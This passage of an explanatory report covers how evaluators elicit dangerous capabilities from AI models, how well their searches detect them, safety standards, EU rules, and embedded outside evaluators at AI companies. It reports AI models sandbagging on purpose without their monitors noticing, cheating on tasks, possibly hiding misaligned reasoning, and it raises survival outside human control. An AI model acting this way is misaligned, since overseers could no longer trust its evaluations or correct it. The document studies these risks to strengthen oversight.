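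They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow predictably as the number of requests increases, so they fit a curve to the ten highest in a small sample and extend it. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase:

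| Number of requests | Probability for the riskiest request |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 2,400 |

This forecast can work even when the behaviour has not appeared, whereas species-discovery estimates, such as Good-Turing, rely on behaviours the tester has already seen at least once.

For the main test, a helpful-only model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous substances. The researchers calculated how likely each request was to produce one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

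Over all the sample sizes they tried, 72 per cent of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some must have been far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests, instead of the riskiest ten, was too low 72 per cent of the time.

The probability of one exact answer is easy to calculate, but a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller test, the researchers therefore sampled whole replies and checked them for a key term. Those forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also tested whether particular instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and their forecasts were again fairly accurate.

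All of these forecasts assume that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their approach after seeing the model's replies, as a determined attacker does. The forecasts are therefore better suited to estimating what a large number of ordinary users will encounter.

### Why the formulas fail for directed searches

In the falsification competition, 15,000 simulations of a car with random inputs never broke its speed limit. The 3/*n* rule gives an upper bound of 0.02 per cent on the share of inputs that break the limit, which is probably correct for inputs drawn at random. But holding the pedal down does break the limit, and the bound may not hold for real driving because drivers do not choose their throttle settings at random.

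Directed searches avoid this problem by looking where a failure seems likely, but their trials are not independent. A red-teamer who tries 1,000 versions of one prompt may have tested only one idea. The trials can also share a flaw. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a bug in the scaffold makes every attempt fail, even a fully capable model has at least a 10 per cent chance of failing 3,000 times in a row, and another 3,000 attempts would not bring that chance below 10 per cent.

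Finding a failure through a directed search does not show how often it occurs either. Schirmeier, Borchert and Spinczyk (2015) point out in *Avoiding Pitfalls in Fault-Injection Based Comparison of Program Susceptibility to Soft Errors* that estimating a rate requires injected faults that closely match real ones. Jones and colleagues note that a search that optimises prompts can find behaviour too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common behaviour by optimising the wrong thing.

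What an empty directed search supports depends on how often it would have succeeded if there had been something to find. Suppose evaluators think it equally likely that a model has an ability or lacks it, and that their search finds such abilities 80 per cent of the time. After an empty search, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model has the ability anyway:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%

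If evaluators were 90 per cent sure that a model had an ability, perhaps because a similar model did, and their search would find it 80 per cent of the time if it were there, then after finding nothing they should still be 64 per cent sure. If they started at 50 per cent and the search would find the ability only 40 per cent of the time, they should be about 38 per cent sure.

Evaluators can estimate a search's detection rate by planting abilities for it to find, but the estimate may be far too high for natural abilities. For example, the fuzzers that found 78 per cent of the planted bugs in tcpdump found none of its reported flaws.

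### From a failed search to an inability

Because evaluators cannot measure the detection rate for natural abilities, they have to argue that their method would have brought the ability out. The essay from Redwood Research breaks that argument into premises. For fine-tuning, it needs all of the following:

1. Whatever makes the model underperform in the test also makes it underperform on the training tasks.
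2. Training penalises underperformance. If people grade the model's attempts, they must be able to tell a poor attempt from the model's best. If they write demonstrations, these must be as good as what the model could do.
3. Training removes the underperformance that it penalises.

Each premise has failed in at least one experiment. In AISI's auditing game, training one of the underperforming models on other tasks did not restore its hacking score. Password-locked models trained on a weaker model's answers often still performed well below their real ability. When researchers used reinforcement learning to unlock mathematical ability, the models gave too few correct answers for training to reward.

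The first premise is hard to establish when there are few tasks. A developer with ten dangerous tasks might choose five at random for training and keep five for testing. With thousands of tasks, a random split would make the two sets similar, but with ten, one of the test tasks may not closely resemble any of the training tasks.

The second premise becomes harder to defend as models improve, though people can compensate for a while by working longer, such as by spending a week checking or improving on something that a model produced in five minutes. Even good human work may be a poor demonstration if a model's best method is different. Redwood Research mentions a set of machine-learning research tasks on which AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to imitate the experts might do worse.

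The essay supports the third premise by arguing that holding back is probably a simple habit, which training should remove with few examples, as it does with refusals. In AISI's game, one demonstration was enough to remove it from both underperforming models. But if a model underperforms on only a few training tasks, its average score hardly changes, and training may leave the habit in place.

Evaluators who only prompt a helpful-only model must instead list the possible causes of underperformance, show that helpful-only training removed most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. Redwood Research considered deliberate and selective sandbagging unlikely in the models of its time because they could barely reason about it. OpenAI has since found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform on purpose without its monitors detecting it, so evaluators can no longer simply assume that such sandbagging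 is unlikely in the strongest models.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Systems without AI can also behave differently under test. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to detect an official emissions test. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

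Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. They put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The results, published in 2014, showed that a BMW generally stayed within the American limit. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory.

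Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, the kind of ad hoc explanation Popper warned about. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

More laboratory tests would not have helped. If 3,000 tests had found no failures, the 3/*n* rule would have put the failure rate below 0.1 per cent, but only for cars in a laboratory. The researchers succeeded because they measured the same gas as before but changed the conditions that the software used to detect a test.

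Evaluators of AI models can apply part of this lesson by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use to see whether it tends to misbehave. That works less well for abilities, because a model in ordinary use may never have occasion to attack a network, and evaluators need to know whether it can before a real attack happens. Volkswagen's engineers also knew what they had built and could have told the regulators, whereas a language model can learn to behave differently under test without its developer intending or noticing it.

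### Safety margins and expiry dates

Elicitation may not bring out a model's full capability, so evaluators leave a *safety margin* between the measured capability and the level they consider dangerous. Redwood Research points out that training need not remove all underperformance if the margin covers what remains.

The margin between a model's score and the score considered dangerous has to cover random variation in the test, any capability the evaluators failed to bring out, and future improvements in tools. Suppose a developer considers a score of 70 per cent dangerous and its model scores 45 per cent. Random variation might account for 7 of the 25 points, which leaves 18 for the other two. When Starace changed only the scaffold and its tools, one model's score rose by 28 points. The same rise would take the developer's model to 73 per cent, above the dangerous level.

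Engineers can often trust their margins more, because the effects of physical stress tend to grow smoothly. A beam that holds three times its intended load will almost certainly hold the intended load. But according to Littlewood and Strigini, software fails because of particular combinations of events rather than too much of some measurable stress. A lift controller that handles three times the normal number of requests may still fail on two ordinary requests that arrive in an unlucky order. Littlewood and Strigini therefore consider stress testing of software more useful for debugging than for measuring dependability.

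Language models fall in between. Their success rates often rise smoothly with the token budget, which makes a margin meaningful. But in AISI's tests, models completed no 32-step attacks on budgets below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator counting only completed attacks would have had no basis for choosing a margin.

A test result also goes out of date. Redwood Research suggests treating a changing deployment as a series of short periods in which conditions are roughly constant, and repeating the evaluation for each. The margin determines how long a period can be. If 12 points remain after allowing for known errors, and better scaffolds add about 2 points a month, the result lasts six months at most. A sudden improvement could make it outdated sooner, as happened when coding agents replaced chatbots in RAND's hacking exercises.

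The lift's test results stay valid longer because nobody outside the company is trying to improve the controller. They no longer apply once the manufacturer changes the software, the hardware or the conditions of use.

### Proof instead of search

If engineers can state exactly what a program must do, they may be able to prove that it does so for every input. Such a proof can take experts years, as it did for seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

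A proof could show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Random testing could never establish this, because there are about 10²⁴¹ possible 100-byte inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini identified two gaps in proofs in 1993. A proof may contain a mistake, and it applies to a formal description of the product rather than the product itself. Checking by computer greatly reduces the first risk. The second remains, because a proof about the brake program holds only if the processor runs the program correctly, and radiation can still flip a bit. Engineers therefore still need fault injection for the hardware. A proof without mistakes can also miss a dangerous behavior if engineers forgot to specify the right requirement, such as that the brake must stay shut when the lift is overloaded.

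In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini knew of no application for which proofs gave practically complete assurance. In 2011 they complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

Nobody has a formal specification of "unable to attack a computer network", so evaluators cannot yet replace elicitation with a proof about the model, but they can sometimes prove something about the target. If a proof rules out memory errors in a library, no model can exploit one there, whatever its scaffold or budget, within the limits of that proof and until someone changes the library.

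## Who requires these searches and who checks them

A company that searches its own product for dangerous behaviour has reasons to stop early, because testing delays the sale and finding a problem delays it further. For cars, factories and aircraft, published standards specify how thorough the search must be, and assessors or regulators check the work. AI developers have mostly written their own rules, although European law now backs some of them.

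### More testing where the harm is worse

Car makers follow ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in cars. Engineers first score each hazard for how badly it could hurt people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it would matter (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the driver to avoid harm (1 to 3). The standard then assigns a level using a table that is equivalent to adding the three scores. A total of 10 puts the hazard at level D, the most demanding. A total of 9 gives level C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. If the same failure could happen only in a situation that drivers rarely meet, the second score would be 2, and the total of 8 would put the hazard at level B.

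For tests of a car's assembled software, the standard recommends fault injection at levels A and B and "highly recommends" it at C and D. A maker that skips a highly recommended method must justify its alternative. The standard also limits the share of hardware faults, weighted by how often they occur, that could defeat a safety requirement on their own. The limit is 10 per cent at level B, 3 per cent at C and 1 per cent at D. Fault injection can provide evidence for these figures. The standard doesn't set the number of faults to inject, so two makers can comply after injecting very different numbers.

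IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses *diagnostic coverage*, the share of dangerous failures that a system's automatic checks detect. Coverage of 60 to 90 per cent counts as low, 90 to 99 per cent as medium and 99 per cent or more as high. A second measure, the *safe failure fraction*, also gives credit for failures that are harmless anyway. Suppose the lift controller has 1,000 failures per billion hours, of which 600 leave the brake shut and 400 could open it, and its checks detect 320 of those 400:

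diagnostic coverage = 320/400 = 80%

safe failure fraction = (600 + 320)/1,000 = 92%

The safe failure fraction helps determine the highest safety level for which engineers may use a component. Manufacturers could once raise the fraction by adding parts unrelated to safety, much as engineers can inflate coverage by injecting faults into memory that the controller never reads. The 2010 edition stopped this by excluding failures that don't affect the safety function.

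Aircraft software has its own standard, DO-178C. In its robustness tests, which resemble Ballista's, engineers supply out-of-range values, start the software under abnormal conditions and simulate failures in data from other equipment. The number of objectives the maker has to meet depends on the worst effect a software failure could have.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Strictest structural coverage required |
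|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Modified condition/decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Branch |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | None |

An independent checker does not always have to come from outside the company. Under DO-178C, the checker may be a colleague of the author but not the author. At level D, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who does not depend on the development department for management, resources or permission to release the product, but who may work for the same company. At the highest level of IEC 61508, the assessor must come from a separate organisation.

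Under all three standards, engineers judge how severe a failure would be before they test. AI developers usually base that judgment on the test results, giving a model stronger safeguards and closer study once it reaches a capability threshold. If an evaluator elicits too little, they therefore miss the capability, and the model also gets weaker safeguards and less study afterwards.

### What European law asks of AI developers

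The EU's AI Act is binding. Developers can show that they comply with it by signing and following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code the EU published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has such risk.

Signatories promise elicitation that is at least state of the art and that minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. The code's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changing the computing budget, scaffold and tools. Evaluators must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and must give it at least the tools it will have in ordinary use. Signatories must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed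 or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

These requirements are sensible but hard to enforce. A regulator who suspects a score is too low would have to show that better methods existed when the developer ran the test. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outsiders without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

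The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, and under its timetable the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that did not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

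### What three developers promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework describing how they test for dangerous abilities. The 2025 editions differ in how much they cover elicitation.

| Framework | Refusals | Scaffold | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A version that almost never refuses the tests | The best available | Where attackers could do it, for example if OpenAI will release the weights |
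| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | A version without safety training that could hide an ability | What a realistic attacker would have | At least basic training in following instructions, using tools and not refusing |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | No specific promise | "Appropriate" scaffolding and other improvements | No specific promise |

OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its critical levels to get a warning before a model reaches one. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new assessment after six months of improvements in elicitation. In February 2026 Anthropic reorganised the policy around regular Risk Reports, so readers now have to check those reports and the documents for each model to find out what Anthropic did.

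None of the three 2025 texts specifies a token budget, a number of expert hours or a detection rate for planted abilities, so a developer could keep every promise in the table and still run a weak search. Each company can also rewrite its own framework, which a car maker cannot do with ISO 26262.

### What a reviewer needs to see

If a developer reports that its model failed all 50 tasks in a hacking test, a reviewer can't judge that claim from the score alone. The reviewer needs the transcripts to see whether the model tried and failed, refused, or lost its connection to a tool. The reviewer also needs the runs that the evaluators discarded, which may include successes. The token budget shows whether the model had time to finish, and the exact version shows whether the tested model is the one on sale. The reviewer must also know whether the evaluators could fine-tune the model or only prompt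 it.

For its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget until then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, which seemed to do worse than METR's, though on a slightly different set of tasks. If METR had counted the runs in which the model cheated as successes, the time horizon would have risen from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. A reader can see from these results that neither the token budget nor the treatment of cheating is likely to have hidden a much more capable model.

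METR's main conclusion was that OpenAI's models were unlikely, in the following six months, to speed up AI research more than tenfold or be able to survive on their own outside human control. It projected a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and argued that even 20 hours would be too short for either danger. The conclusion depends on OpenAI making no sudden breakthrough, and METR relied partly on confidential information from OpenAI to support the 20-hour figure.

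Besides OpenAI's assurances about elicitation, which METR did not verify, METR relied on OpenAI's statements that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide such reasoning, the transcripts might look just as innocent. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed all of this, so readers can separate what METR measured from what OpenAI told it, but the disclosure does not make OpenAI's statements stronger evidence.

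Charnock and colleagues propose three levels for describing an evaluator's access, which combine access to the model with information about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read replies | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | See some internal data, such as the probabilities of words | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
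| AL3 | Examine all the internals and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | A radical jump in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

The access level matters because an evaluator at AL1 could not have done the fine-tuning that exposed the underperforming models in AISI's auditing game. Time matters too, and Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

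Evaluators with more access could leak trade secrets or ways around a model's safeguards, and the developer's staff have to spend time supervising them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can mostly manage these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read documents on site.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

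In early 2026, four companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI went further and agreed to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally.

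The terms differ in ways that affect what the public will learn.

| Arrangement | Staff and time | Access | What the company can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Sensitive information in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions |
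| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of the agreed categories. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo rules out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo cannot publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work "meta-transparency".

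That right is especially valuable when evaluators find nothing. One claim Apollo will assess is that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not lead the models to subvert their developers' control. If Apollo finds no subversion, readers will need to know which records it could not search. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* similarly promises to list every request for further access, whether OpenAI granted it, and how each decision affected the conclusions.

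The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more troubling, because a model can do damage inside a company before its release. Transluce could find serious misbehaviour in such a model and still publish a report that omits it. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings, so OpenAI's directors would know about the problem even if the public did not.

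OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but considered the pilot a retreat from Altman's pledge. By 4 December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might not be able to reach a definite conclusion as a result, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

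Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because publishing a flaw early helps attackers. The delay makes less sense when assessors find that a developer's tests are too weak, because that finding is of little use to attackers and may be urgent for anyone deciding whether to rely on the tests.

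### Two negative claims under review

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability is harder to review once models pass most of the tests, because few failed runs are left to read. This had already happened when METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But most of the autonomy tests no longer distinguished between strong models, and the judgement about the model's capability rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Employees who use a model every day may judge it well, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

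METR had much more access for its review of the August report, and it disagreed with part of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A few days later, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, citing expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones. An outsider with only the public version of the report would have found METR's objection much harder to make.

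In November, Anthropic also judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of two thresholds, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. It already treated an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as reaching the lower threshold, which concerns weapons that are not novel. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

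Accepting the result is consistent with distrusting the alarm. Suppose successive models score 40, 43 and 46 on a test where 70 is dangerous. The third model is probably safe in this respect, but the fourth could still reach 70. "Novel" work is harder to judge because evaluators have no known answer to compare it with. They have to rely on easier tasks and on experts' opinions about how much those tasks reveal.

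### Independence, money and failures in service

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that governments place inside large banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR's staff would count as independent under the rules for accountants.

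The point about authority is stronger than the one about friendship, because friends can disagree in public, as METR did over the August report. METR has no legal power to enter the building or stop a release. It needs the company's consent for both, and an evaluator that expects to need that consent again has a reason to be tactful.

Payment creates a similar problem. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs for its pilot and provides equipment and an office, but pays it nothing else. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic plans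 to propose by 15 December a way for governments to support embedded evaluators.

Engineers have not solved these problems either. Manufacturers often pay the firms that certify their products, and the American aviation regulator lets some Boeing employees approve work on the regulator's behalf. The regulator certified Boeing's 737 MAX under this arrangement, with flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

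After the second crash, regulators around the world grounded the aircraft for more than a year and a half. Investigators published what had gone wrong, and Boeing changed the software to compare readings from two sensors. Engineers regularly get this kind of correction because a crashed aircraft is hard to hide and official investigators have a right to the wreckage. Engineers also learn from repair records which parts fail most often.

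AI evaluators rarely learn from real misuse that they underestimated a model. A criminal who gets a model to do something its developer thought impossible has no reason to report it. The developer may find the conversation in its records, but it may have no records if the criminal downloaded the model. The closest thing to an accident investigation so far is METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code.

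### Whether AI testing is ready for fixed criteria

Some evaluators think it is too early to write standards for AI like the engineers'. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues this about the risk of losing control of AI systems. Cotra works at METR but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that auditing AI companies against their claims about this risk would achieve little, because the claims are too vague to verify or disprove and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Cotra says outside investigators should instead produce evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge the investigators' work.

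Fixed criteria could also do harm. A standard written in 2025 might have required tests only with chatbots, which coding agents soon overtook. Companies might stop searching once they met the standard, even if they knew of better methods.

A standard can set requirements for how testing is done without setting a pass mark. DO-178C specifies which activities an aircraft maker must carry out, who must check them and which records to keep, but it does not require the maker to measure how often its software fails. AI evaluators could agree on similar requirements now, covering the budget, the model version, the failed runs and the evaluators' access. The AI Evaluator Forum has started with AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.

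The comparison with aircraft software is limited because AI evaluation lacks a similar track record. The first edition of DO-178 dates from the early 1980s, and regulators have since seen how software developed under it behaves over many millions of flights. That record is much of the reason to trust the process, since nobody can measure its end result directly. AI evaluators can copy the paperwork now, but they do not yet know which of their activities are associated with models that turn out to be safe.
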